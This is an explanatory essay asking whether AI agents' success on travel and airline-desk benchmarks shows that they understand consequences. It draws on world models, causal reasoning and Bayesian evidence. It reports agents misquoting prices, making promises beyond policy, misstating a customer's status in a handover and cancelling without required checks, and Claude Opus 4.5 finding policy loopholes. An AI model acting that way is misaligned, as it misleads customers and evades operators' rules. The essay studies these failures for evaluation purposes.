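# Does success at real tasks show that an AI agent understands consequences?

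## What it would mean for a booking agent to understand consequences

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Agents now book flights, change reservations and run other software for people. Developers mostly judge them by the outcome, such as whether they booked the right seat on the right day within the budget. It is a separate question whether a good outcome also shows that the agent understood what its actions would cause. Researchers who study animals and philosophers who write about machines have argued about versions of this question for decades. The answer matters in practice because an agent that books well out of habit will probably keep doing so while new trips resemble the old ones, but may fail without warning on a trip that doesn't.

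In the common design, the model writes out some reasoning, sends one request to outside software, reads the reply and starts again. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) applies this design to travel planning. Each request is a tool call. A read call only fetches information, while a write call changes something, such as a booking. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its messages, tool calls and results on one task. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) represents a trajectory as an alternating sequence (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ) of observations o and actions a.

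Real agent runs can look very tidy. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), includes a run in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 planned a trip from New York to Denver in nine calls. Its steps included searching for business-class flights, filtering out departures before seven in the morning, and looking for a hotel with a gym and a rental car with an automatic gearbox and insurance. Each filter worked on the stored results of an earlier search, so one wrong reference would have spoiled the steps that followed. But all nine calls only retrieved information, so a mistake would have just wasted some time, unlike a mistaken purchase.

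### One booking, step by step

Suppose a woman in Manchester asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on 12 March. She already has a ticket with another airline from Lisbon to Madeira, leaving at 15:10 that day. She doesn't mention this ticket because she isn't thinking about it, but the agent can read the mailbox that holds it.

The agent's search returns two flights. One lands at 09:30 and costs €118. The other lands at 14:20 and costs €96 for a non-refundable ticket or €141 for a refundable one. The search is a read call, so it changes nothing at the airline, but it determines which flights the agent can choose from. If the agent had asked for only the cheapest result, the search would have left out the early flight.

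Next the agent selects the €96 fare. This is a write call, because it makes the airline take the seat off sale for twenty minutes while it waits for payment. No money has moved yet, and letting the hold lapse would undo the selection. But by choosing this fare, the agent has also chosen an arrival time and refund terms that the request didn't mention.

Then the agent pays, and cancelling, which was free a minute earlier, now costs her €96. The payment caused this loss, even though the tool's reply contains only a receipt number and she won't notice the loss unless she cancels. If the payment tool hangs and the agent tries again, she may also pay twice. Finally the agent confirms the booking, the airline issues the ticket, and the agent receives the word "confirmed". She now has the cheapest flight on 12 March, as she asked.

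A traveller saves €22 by buying the two flights of her trip to Madeira separately. The first lands at 14:20, and the second airline stops accepting suitcases at 14:30. Her suitcase hasn't reached the baggage belt by then, so she misses the flight to Madeira. Because she bought the tickets separately, neither airline owes her another seat. The hotel in Madeira still charges her for the night. *WorldTravel*, a travel-planning benchmark, was designed with such chains in mind. One museum ticket or dinner reservation affects everything after it, and a missed time slot can make the whole itinerary impossible.

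The same four calls would have been faultless for a traveller with no onward ticket, so we can't tell from them whether the agent considered a possible connection. A read call to the mailbox before the payment would at least be a sign that it did.

### What the agent would have to know

The state of a situation is everything about it that matters for what happens next. Here that takes in the seats left on each flight, the money in the account, the onward ticket and the suitcase. Agents rarely see all of it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard notation for how a state changes:

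sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ, e)

In words: the next state depends, with some element of chance, on the present state sₜ, the action aₜ and the particular environment e. The agent does not have sₜ. It has a history hₜ of what it has observed and done so far, a goal g, and some way of turning these into a next action, which researchers call a policy:

aₜ ~ π( · | hₜ, g)

Comparing the two lines shows how an agent could succeed without foresight. An agent needs only a policy to act. A good policy may contain a good approximation to p, and Zhu thinks that effective decisions often require something of the kind, but the definition doesn't require it. An agent could select, pay and confirm because those steps followed the words "cheapest flight" in thousands of examples.

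Behavioural competence means reliably getting the right outcome, whatever produces it. Most agent benchmarks measure this, including one that simulates an airline desk and compares the final booking records with the correct ones. A world model is information in a system that lets one predict the next state from the current state and an action. The idea is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting.

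The same article describes the main rival explanation, "bags of heuristics", meaning many disconnected rules of thumb that each suit some situations but don't form a consistent picture. "Take the cheap fare on short trips" could be one. Quanta Magazine favors this explanation for today's generative AI. That is a broad verdict on many systems, and an agent might combine the two, with a decent model of refunds but only rules of thumb about airports.

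Researchers use "world model" loosely and often misunderstand one another as a result. Zhu counts as a world model any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Upreti and colleagues mean the record an agent keeps of its task, its tools and its own limits, some of which may be stored in a file outside the language model. The sense relevant to consequences is narrower and covers only models that predict what an action leads to.

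### Seeing, doing and what-if questions

Good prediction is not quite enough for understanding consequences. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to formalize causal reasoning, distinguishes seeing that two things go together from knowing what happens when somebody changes one of them. He writes P(y | x) for the probability of y among the cases where x happens to hold, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if someone makes x hold.

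Fare type can predict missed connections without affecting them. Suppose a set of travel records covers 1,000 trips with a connection, half made by seasoned travellers and half by occasional ones. Seasoned travellers miss 2% of their connections because they leave plenty of time between flights, while occasional travellers miss 10%. Fare type has no effect on whether anyone misses a plane, but 400 of the 500 seasoned travellers bought flexible fares, against only 100 of the 500 occasional ones. Of the 500 people with flexible fares, 8 + 10 = 18 missed their connection, or 3.6%. Of the 500 with non-refundable fares, 2 + 40 = 42 did, or 8.4%.

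An agent that has absorbed these records can predict missed connections from fares rather well. If it then buys the woman in Manchester the €141 ticket in order to protect her connection, it wastes €45. Suppose someone gave every traveller a flexible fare:

P(miss | do(flexible)) = ½ × 2% + ½ × 10% = 6%

The figure is also 6% if everybody gets a non-refundable fare. The flexible fare would change her refund but not her connection, while putting her on the earlier plane would change the connection.

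A causal model is a world model that also predicts what would change if one part of the situation were altered from outside. Zhu makes a related distinction between passive models, which learn regularities by watching, and action-conditioned models, which predict how an environment responds to an action. An action-conditioned model need not be causal. A model that treats "buy a flexible fare" as the action, but learns only from the records above, would still give 3.6%. To get to 6%, it would need information about the kind of traveller, or training data from trips where the fare was chosen at random.

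In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher of science James Woodward argues that someone who grasps a cause can say what would have happened if things had been different. For the Lisbon booking, such questions include whether the traveller would have caught the Madeira flight if she had landed at 09:30, brought only hand luggage, or had both flights on one ticket. They also include what she would lose by cancelling tonight, and what she would have lost by cancelling before the payment. Woodward's approach allows for degrees of understanding, since a person may be able to answer many such questions or few. A causal relation can also hold under some changes but not others. For example, fifty minutes may be enough for a traveller with a rucksack but not for one with a suitcase.

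As a working definition, an agent understands consequences if it can tell what would follow from the actions it takes and those it doesn't, and uses this knowledge to choose between them. Philosophers dispute whether real understanding takes more than that. The second condition is easy to overlook. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some agents recognised in their reasoning that they needed to keep costs down, then picked items more or less at random, including some expensive ones. Similarly, an agent that can state the refund rule but doesn't consider it before paying meets only part of the definition.

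Understanding in this sense also varies from one domain to the next, even within travel. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) gave 15 agents 800 trips to plan, of which 267 were impossible because a hotel didn't exist, a flight didn't run or the budget was below the lowest achievable cost. The best agent, GPT-5.6, refused 97.0% of the impossible trips for the correct reason, but it got same-day travel times wrong on 13.3% of the tasks where these came up. On 53.7% of the tasks with unstated needs, such as facilities for a disabled traveller or a family with children, it missed at least one of those needs. Only 46.2% of its plans for possible trips were right in every respect.

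The agents had a tool that computed travel times with the scorer's own formula, so the timing result partly measures whether an agent used it. The unstated needs came from a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveller, and a sensible person might have drawn up a slightly different list. Still, there is plainly no single answer to whether GPT-5.6 understands travel.

### What one success is worth

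How far should a successful booking move someone's opinion? Take an observer who is undecided, and who puts the chance that a certain agent understands the consequences of its bookings at 50%. (Treating understanding as a yes-or-no matter keeps the sums short.) Suppose agents that understand pass a given booking task 90% of the time, and agents that don't pass it 80% of the time. The agent passes. By Bayes' rule the chance that it understands is now

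(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

If agents that understand consequences book flawlessly 90% of the time and agents that don't do so 80% of the time, a flawless booking raises an observer's confidence that the agent understands from 50% to about 53%. For a given starting confidence, the size of the increase depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the agent understands than if it does not. Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. If agents with understanding passed a different test 80% of the time and agents without it passed 10% of the time, the ratio would be 8, and a pass would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to about 89%.

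Difficulty alone doesn't make the second test better, since a test that both sorts of agent pass 5% of the time is extremely hard but gives no evidence about understanding. The observer's conclusion also depends on their starting estimate. An observer who began at 10% would be at 11% after a pass on the booking task and at 47% after a pass on the better test. The booking task is more informative when the agent fails it. An agent with understanding fails 10% of the time and one without fails 20% of the time, so a failure takes the undecided observer down to 33%.

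Running more bookings may add little evidence, because an agent that passes or fails one booking tends to do the same on similar ones. Suppose the 80% arises because four in five of the agents without understanding have picked up a habit that works every time on this kind of booking. Suppose also that nine in ten of the agents with understanding handle the software well enough to pass every time, while the tenth always fails. Ten passes in a row are then exactly as probable as one pass for both sorts of agent, so the observer stays at 53%, even after a hundred passes. If ten passes were instead ten independent pieces of evidence, the ratio would be 1.125 to the tenth power, about 3.2, and the observer would reach 76%.

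Actual agents presumably fall somewhere between these two extremes. Repeating a task is a good way to establish that an agent behaves competently, which is worth knowing, but more repetitions soon stop adding evidence about what produces that competence.

A better use of the tenth booking is a transfer test, which changes the situation so that an agent following a learned habit behaves differently from one that understands the cause. One version could move the Madeira flight to 19:00 and another could delete it from the mailbox, with the request and prices unchanged. An agent that understands the connection should buy the €96 fare in both versions, but take the early plane or ask a question when the Madeira flight leaves at 15:10. An agent that habitually buys the cheapest ticket gets the first two versions right and the 15:10 version wrong, so the score has to cover all of them.

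The weak point in this reasoning is the source of the percentages. The ones above are made up. Nobody has a set of agents known to lack understanding on which to measure a pass rate, so the lower figure always rests on an argument about what habits could achieve. Upreti and colleagues propose measuring agents under deliberate disturbances, such as errors planted in tool replies. They expect that agents with equal task scores will have different profiles and fail differently in use, but they have not yet run the experiment.

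### The rise of scores on TravelPlanner

If what matters is how often agents without understanding pass, recent results on travel tasks are a reason for caution, because scores rose for several reasons at once. In February 2024 Xie and colleagues released TravelPlanner, a set of 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, with six search tools and close to four million records of flights, restaurants and lodgings. A plan passes only if it meets every constraint that applies, including the budget, the house rules and common sense, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. Human annotators had made a valid plan for every request, taking about 12 minutes each. GPT-4 passed on 0.6% of requests, and on only 4.4% even when the researchers gave it all the information it needed.

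Some of the failures look very much like failures of foresight. When given the information, GPT-4 respected minimum-stay rules in only 29 to 37% of plans, depending on difficulty, and kept to the budget in 25 to 37%. Xie and colleagues single out these two constraints because meeting them requires an agent to anticipate how a present choice will affect the rest of the trip. For example, a flat with a three-night minimum is unsuitable if the traveller will leave after two nights.

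Within a year, models could solve almost all of the benchmark's tasks, though not through foresight. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's pass rate from 5.6% in a single attempt to 95.6%, and a larger model then solved the remaining tasks. The model writes up to 800 candidate plans per task. An ordinary program checks each plan and reports in words which constraints it breaks, and the model repairs and recombines the better ones. Much of the looking ahead therefore happens in the checker. The woman in Manchester has no such program to check the agent's plans before it charges her bank card, and she can't discard bad bookings the way the model discards bad plans.

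Newer results have a similar ambiguity. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) reports 91.67% with the model DeepSeek-V3, inside a framework that gives each part of the trip its own decision tree and then coordinates the trees. Without the coordination, the figure drops to 75.56%. In *AutoRefine*, Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a much more recent model, GPT-5.6-terra, on 180 of the tasks. It passed 34.4% in a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls. The same model, unchanged, passed 80.6% once it could use a collection of rules, procedures and helper agents that the researchers' system had compiled from earlier runs.

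One of those helpers checks every available lodging against the length of the stay, the size of the party and the cost, and may not report success until it has covered the whole list. These instructions spell out the anticipation that GPT-4 lacked in 2024. The system as a whole may now have a piece of causal knowledge, or it may have a longer and more careful habit. The 80.6% result is compatible with either. Testing it on a new kind of hotel rule, one that never came up in the earlier runs, would be a better test than running another 180 trips.

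## The simulated airline desk: what a passed or failed booking task records

In TravelPlanner, an agent only produces a plan, so a poor choice costs nobody money. In τ-bench, the agent works at a simulated airline's service desk and changes bookings while a customer waits. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe this desk and a similar one for an online shop, both of which they built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. Other researchers have since reviewed many individual trajectories from both desks, and their findings help us examine what a pass or a fail records.

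### How the desk works

The airline is a database of 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 American cities. The agent can access it only through five read calls and six write calls. The read calls do things like fetch a reservation or search for direct flights. The write calls book a trip, cancel one, send a compensation certificate, or change a trip's flights, bags or passengers. The agent can also use a calculator or transfer the customer to a human colleague.

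A second language model plays the customer. It follows a short brief that the agent never sees, with the customer's identity, wishes and fallback positions, and it can't see the agent's tool calls. The agent, for its part, has the airline's written policy. These rules matter most for what follows:

- Customers can cancel any ticket within 24 hours of booking it, or if the airline has cancelled the flight.
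- After 24 hours they can still cancel a business ticket. They can cancel an economy or basic economy ticket only if they bought insurance and have a reason that it covers.
- Customers can't change the flights on a basic economy ticket. On other tickets they can, as long as the origin, the destination and the type of trip stay the same.
- Customers can move any ticket to another cabin, even a basic economy ticket, if they pay the difference in price.
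- Before any write call, the agent must list the details and get a clear yes from the customer.

The software enforces only some of the airline's rules. It returns an error if the agent enters a payment card that isn't in the customer's profile, but it confirms a cancellation that breaks the rules, because Yao and colleagues left that check to the agent. The agent therefore has to check the rules before cancelling a ticket, since the confirmation won't reveal a mistake.

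When the conversation ends, a program works out the score:

r = r_action × r_output

r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to a reference database, and 0 otherwise. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as the size of a refund, and 0 otherwise. The agent passes only if both are 1. This scoring works only if each brief allows a single correct final database, so Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations with GPT-4-turbo and reworded the briefs until they saw no ambiguity. The scoring is fast and needs no human judge. Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for good service, since an agent could make the right change without asking the customer to confirm it.

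They also measure consistency. If an agent passes c out of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that it would pass k attempts in a row is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The average over all tasks is called pass^k. An agent with six passes in eight attempts scores 75% for one attempt but only 15/70, or 21%, for four. This is a strict measure of behavioural competence, though not of what produces it.

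*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company's help desk, where the customer can also act. A customer whose mobile data has stopped working has a simulated phone with 30 tools of its own, and the agent has to talk them through steps such as checking the status bar or turning off airplane mode. The scoring program checks the end result, such as whether the phone has a connection. Success rates fell by around 20 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer instead of operating everything themselves.

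Although an agent at the telephone desk has to keep track of a phone it can't see, it can get far without much foresight by following the written policy, which often sets out step-by-step procedures for common faults. The airline tasks are short. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that the reference solutions average 3.0 tool calls per task in τ-bench and 3.2 in τ²-bench, which leaves little room for long chains of effects.

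### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 GPT-4o passed 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks, the best result among the twelve models Yao and colleagues tried. The top score is 56% on the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline*, which uses the original tasks and no longer adds new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model passed 70.1% of the original airline tasks, 88.9% of the shop tasks and 98.2% of the telephone desk tasks. The model passed 87.8% of the airline tasks in a version that Anthropic had corrected.

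These figures come from different set-ups. Anthropic, for example, added instructions aimed at Claude's known weaknesses and used another Claude model as the customer. The figures also date from 2025 or earlier, and today's leading models probably do better.

An early experiment by Yao and colleagues shows how much of a score can come from common sense about shopping and travel. They deleted the policy from the agent's instructions and reran the tasks. At the shop, GPT-4o dropped only from 61.2% to 56.8%. It passed nearly as many tasks without seeing the rules, so a pass there is little evidence that the agent applied them. At the airline desk, it dropped from 33.2% to 10.8%, so it must have been using the airline's rules at least some of the time. The weaker GPT-3.5 scored about 10% there with or without them. Using a rule is still a smaller achievement than foreseeing an effect, because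 an agent can match "basic economy" to "no changes" without any idea of what a change would do.

### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that sends empty replies. It passed 38% of the original airline tasks, more than the GPT-4o agent did.

Some customers at the desk ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database for these tasks is the same as the starting one, so an agent that never acts can pass. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, which requires that an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A second requirement, outcome validity, is that a positive score indicates success at the task. They found each kind of problem in seven of the ten agent benchmarks they audited.

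Half of the 26 entries on the Princeton leaderboard score below the 38% that an empty reply would get, including one with GPT-5 and one with Claude Opus 4.1. These agents failed some tasks that an empty reply would have passed, but they aren't worse in any useful sense, because they also solved tasks that required action. GPT-4o without the policy must have failed most of the tasks that an empty reply would have passed, presumably because it did what the customers asked.

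So a correct refusal is some evidence against one kind of ignorance, granting every request, but no evidence against doing nothing. Paired tasks would test for both. The two versions of each task would be identical except that the customer has a basic economy ticket in one and an economy ticket in the other. An agent that does nothing would pass only one version of each pair, and so would an agent that grants every request.

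*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes two runs of an impossible task that show how much a pass can leave out. A customer named Sophia Taylor has a family emergency and wants to cancel a $128 basic economy ticket from Charlotte to Phoenix. She has no insurance and booked more than a week ago, so the agent should refuse.

GPT-5 refused to cancel the customer's ticket, move it to another day, or add insurance after the fact. It tried once to transfer her to a human, although she had ruled that out. Then it found her a new flight on 22 May for $186, with insurance, and she accepted. Mistral-Large-3 told her it could cancel the ticket immediately and add a $100 goodwill certificate, though the policy allowed neither. It also mentioned a flight it had never looked up. She agreed to the cancellation.

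In both runs the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could make its next tool call. The database did not change, and both agents passed. If GPT-5 had made the legitimate booking, it would have failed, because the reference database contained no new reservation.

### The booking made this morning

An agent can also pass a task that does require action without knowing whether the action was allowed. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who asks to cancel a reservation, gives its number and says she made it this morning. A careful agent looks up the reservation, sees that it was made today and cancels it under the 24-hour rule, while a less careful one takes her word and cancels without checking. If she was telling the truth, both agents leave the database in the same state, so both pass.

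Rabinovich and colleagues, who work at IBM Research, call the second case a near miss: a correct outcome reached without the check needed to know that the action was allowed. They detect near misses as follows:

1. A language model turns the written policy into a small program for each write call. The program for cancellations fetches the reservation and tests, among other things, whether the customer made it less than 24 hours ago.
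2. After an agent has finished a task, the detector goes to each write call in its trajectory and runs the matching program with the same details.
3. Whenever that program makes a read call, the detector searches the earlier part of the trajectory for the same call, or for another one that would have returned the same information. A list of all the customer's reservations would do instead of the single reservation.
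4. If it finds none, the agent acted without the information, and the detector reports a near miss.

A customer's own statement doesn't count as a source, so "I booked this morning" leaves the check undone.

The researchers ran six models on τ²-verified, a corrected edition of the airline tasks, with four attempts at each of the 50 tasks. Near misses made up 8.4% (Qwen2.5-72b) to 17.3% (GPT-5-chat) of the runs in which the agent made a write call. The share among the successful ones must be higher, because these runs include failures and a near miss is by definition a pass. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which had the lowest overall failure rate at 22.9%, had a near miss in 14.0% of its runs with write calls.

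One of the researchers read about 400 runs by hand and found exactly the same near misses as the adopted version of the detector. Another version, whose search code came from a different model, reported more than twice as many because it failed to detect checks that the agents had made. The 8 to 17% figure therefore depends on how carefully the detector is built, but the hand count supports it for the two models it covered.

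Agents most often skipped checking whether a new flight still had the status "available" before moving a passenger onto it. Some also used the payment method from the original booking without checking the customer's profile, though that method might no longer be valid. In both cases the agent acted on old or assumed information that happened to be correct.

One could reply that trusting the customer is often reasonable. Most people know when they booked a flight, and a human clerk who doubted every customer would be slow and unpleasant. Suppose one customer in fifty gets the date wrong, and each wrongful cancellation costs the airline $200. Skipping the check then costs $4 per customer on average. If checking meant a ten-minute phone call to another office, a sensible clerk would skip it.

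At the simulated desk, though, checking takes one read call, and the policy requires agents to make sure that the rules apply. Trusting without checking is therefore hard to defend as a way of doing the job, but it may not show a lack of understanding, because an agent might foresee the risk and accept it. Varying the stakes would help distinguish these cases. An agent that weighs the risk should check more often for a $6,000 group booking than for a $60 ticket, while one that has never considered the risk should check equally often for both.

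The more direct transfer test keeps the customer's words and changes the booking date to last week. An agent that takes the customer's word without checking the date will cancel when it should refuse. The airline tasks already include some customers who make false claims, and the six models broke the policy outright in 12 to 22% of all runs. Models with more violations didn't clearly have more near misses. This suggests that one can't estimate an agent's lucky passes from its visible mistakes, though six models are limited evidence.

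### Passes with a false statement or a wrong forecast

Cao and colleagues, who work at the travel-technology company Amadeus, used a much wider net. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 at both desks, with four attempts per task, and called a pass a "corrupt success" if the agent violated at least one of six criteria:

- Policy compliance: the agent's actions respected the rules.
- Policy faithfulness: the agent described the rules correctly to the customer.
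- Execution consistency: the agent did what it claimed to have done.
- Data faithfulness: the prices, times and other facts it gave matched what its tools had returned.
- Intent adherence: it respected the customer's stated wishes.
- Question fulfilment: it answered every direct question or explained why it didn't.

| Agent | Desk | Passes | Passes that meet all six criteria | Share of passes judged corrupt |
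|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

At the shop, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on ordinary passes and loses to it clearly once the six criteria apply.

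GPT-5 judged each run, including its own, by reading the policy, the reference solution and the whole transcript. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 of its findings by hand and agreed with 89.3%. They also checked all 131 airline passes that it had called corrupt and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2%, depending on the agent. These checks catch false accusations but don't show how many corrupt passes GPT-5 missed, and it might be less likely to flag behavior typical of its own runs.

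Even one small misstatement disqualifies a pass, and many of the violations have little to do with foresight. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 23:00. The error could leave him waiting at the airport for six hours, but the model misreported a fact rather than failing to predict an effect.

An agent can also pass a task after wrongly predicting what its action will do. A customer named Omar Rossi asked Mistral-Large-3 to upgrade his reservation from basic economy to economy. Without looking up any economy fares, the agent told him that the upgrade would cost $69, and he agreed to pay with his gift card. The agent made the change, and the airline charged $209, about three times the quoted price. The agent still received a perfect score because the reference solution contained the same upgrade, so the database matched.

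Kimi-K2-Thinking repeatedly offered customers refunds to a travel certificate after a flight change. The policy requires such refunds to go to a gift card or credit card, and the software rejected the certificate. The agent then used the customer's gift card without asking again. In the two cases that Cao and colleagues describe in detail, the reference solution happened to use the same gift card. The agent relied on the error message to catch a mistake it should have foreseen. This is harmless as long as the software rejects every mistake, but the desk's cancel tool accepts cancellations that the policy forbids.

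Sometimes the damage would come after the conversation ends. In one task, a customer claimed Gold membership and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked her up and found that she was a regular member, but when it transferred her to a human colleague, its summary called her a Gold member. The colleague might well have paid her compensation because of that summary. The simulation stops at the handover, with the database unchanged and the task marked as passed.

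Cao and colleagues don't count wrong forecasts separately from other violations, so we don't know what share of passes contain a wrong forecast. Subtracting 27% or 78% from a score therefore doesn't give the share of tasks passed with understanding.

### Errors in the reference answers and the tools

The scores can be too low as well as too high. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined runs of the airline tasks and concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered leading agents' measured consistency over five attempts by nearly 50%. The simulated customers also add noise. Barres and colleagues found that the customer made mistakes in 40% of conversations at the original shop desk, and critical ones in 12%. At their own telephone desk, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can do or report,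 the figures were 16% and 6%.

Correcting the tasks can change how agents compare. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 were practically tied at 70.1% and 70%. On Anthropic's corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%.

Test material can also leak into the agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, discarded all results from one agent set-up after finding that its file of worked examples contained tasks from the airline test. In other runs, they found agents using the wrong credit card for a booking.

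Even a correct reference answer is of little use if the simulated tools behave wrongly. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the tools in four benchmarks with the tools' documentation. One tool at the telephone desk adds mobile data to a customer's line. Its documentation requires the line to be active, but a programmer had disabled that check. When the researchers ran the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80.

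An agent that had read the documentation might have expected an error when topping up a suspended line, as would happen at a real telephone company, but the simulation returned none. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 test runs around this defect, and the scoring program rewarded the agent for topping up the suspended line in every one. When they repaired the tool, the same runs failed. None of the benchmark's reference solutions involves the defect, so it may have had little effect on published scores. MedAgentBench, a clinical benchmark in the same audit, has a more basic problem. Its software reports that each new entry in a patient's record has gone through, although it never changes any record, and the scoring program counts that message as evidence that the entry was made.

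A simulation can only credit an agent for correctly predicting consequences if actions in the simulation have the right consequences. At the airline desk they mostly do, and corrected versions of the tasks exist. The corrections don't resolve the question about near misses, because Rabinovich and colleagues found those near misses on a corrected version.

### A ticket that nobody can change

Failed tasks give evidence as mixed as passed tasks do. In 2024 a customer at the shop desk wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. Under the policy, agents can make only one exchange per order and should first collect all the items to be exchanged. GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away, which made the second exchange impossible. This is about as clear a failure of foresight as a benchmark can record, because the agent had the rule in its instructions.

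Claude Opus 4.5 also got a zero, for doing nearly the opposite. In several airline tasks, a customer asks to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, and the reference solution is to refuse. But the airline's rules let customers upgrade any ticket to a higher cabin, and customers in higher cabins can change their flights. According to the system card, the model wrote in its reasoning, "Wait—this could be a solution!" and proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flights, with the option of downgrading at the end.

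The model used another loophole when it cancelled a reservation and made a new one with the desired dates, on the grounds that this wasn't a "modification". It used these loopholes at several stages of its training, without any instruction to look for them. Anthropic thinks that sympathy for customers in trouble played a part, since the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking" in a case where the customer had lost a family member and needed to reschedule.

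Whether the zero was fair is open to dispute, even within Anthropic. In its launch announcement, quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". In the system card, it instead describes an outcome that the policy "was designed to prevent" and a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. It advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or measure how well they follow policies.

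The benchmark's creators were not entirely consistent either. The opening illustration in Yao and colleagues' paper shows an agent that correctly refuses to change a basic economy flight and then proposes to cancel and rebook. That is one of the two routes that later counted against Claude, although it is legitimate only if the customer meets the conditions for cancelling. The judge in Cao and colleagues' study marked Kimi-K2-Thinking down for telling a customer that basic economy tickets can't change, because it had left out the exception for cabin upgrades, which Claude had lost a point for using.

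For the question of understanding, the fairness of the mark matters less than the route itself. It consists of two actions and three states of the reservation:

(basic economy, old flight) → upgrade → (economy, old flight) → change → (economy, new flight)

The rules forbid a flight change before the upgrade and allow it afterward. An agent that finds this route by foresight has to predict the state after the upgrade and work out what the rules would allow then. This counts as a small use of a world model under the working definition, because the agent chooses the upgrade for what it will make possible later.

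### Foreseeing two steps or matching two sentences

The model might have done this without foresight. In the policy, the rule about cabin changes is directly below the rule about flight changes and contains the phrase "including basic economy". A model trained on many arguments about fare rules might match the two sentences and reproduce a familiar trick. The written reasoning is some evidence of foresight, because it puts the steps in the right order and connects them, but a model could write out a remembered procedure in the same form.

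When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out both direct and indirect routes to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. The behaviour therefore depended on the wording, and a company can prevent it. But both explanations still fit, because the model may have recognised that the upgrade would lead to a modification, or the stricter wording may simply have made it refuse more. Testing it with a customer who wants to upgrade for a wider seat and keep the same flights would help distinguish them. The new wording gives no reason to refuse that customer, so an agent that traces the effects should still agree, but one that has merely become more cautious might not.

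A sharper test would change what the upgrade does. Suppose the policy also said that a ticket keeps the change rules of the fare the customer first bought. The customer could still upgrade, and tickets bought as economy could still be changed, but upgrading would no longer make a ticket changeable. An agent that works out the state after each step would not upgrade the ticket in order to change the flight, while one that has learned "upgrade, then change" would charge the customer for a better seat and then either be unable to change the flight or break the rule.

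An agent that understands why an upgrade helps with a flight change should also be able to see that it helps with a cancellation. Under the rules listed above, customers can cancel a business ticket at any time, so Sophia Taylor, who had a $128 basic economy ticket and a family emergency, could have upgraded to business and then cancelled. If the business fare was $600, she would have paid another $472 and received a $600 refund, and so recovered the full price of the ticket she supposedly couldn't cancel. This route would count as a failure under the reference solution, so the score alone would again mislead. One would have to read the trajectory to see whether the agent considered it.

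The trajectory could also show how far ahead the agent had looked. Suppose the upgrade to economy costs $80 and the flight the customer wants is full. An agent that upgrades before searching for a seat has spent $80 of the customer's money on a plan that can't work. An agent that looks ahead searches before it upgrades, and that early search is better evidence of foresight than the finished booking.

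## A machine that books every trip from a table: whether inner workings matter

An agent that checks for a free seat before paying for an upgrade gives better evidence of foresight than one that merely ends up with the right booking. But checking first is still behaviour, and a machine could in principle do it at the right moment without working anything out. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to show that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one was intelligent. If he is right, watching an agent could never strictly prove that it understands what it does.

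### Block's machine

Block's target was a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. He first made the definition as strong as he could. In the final version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. (By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever.)

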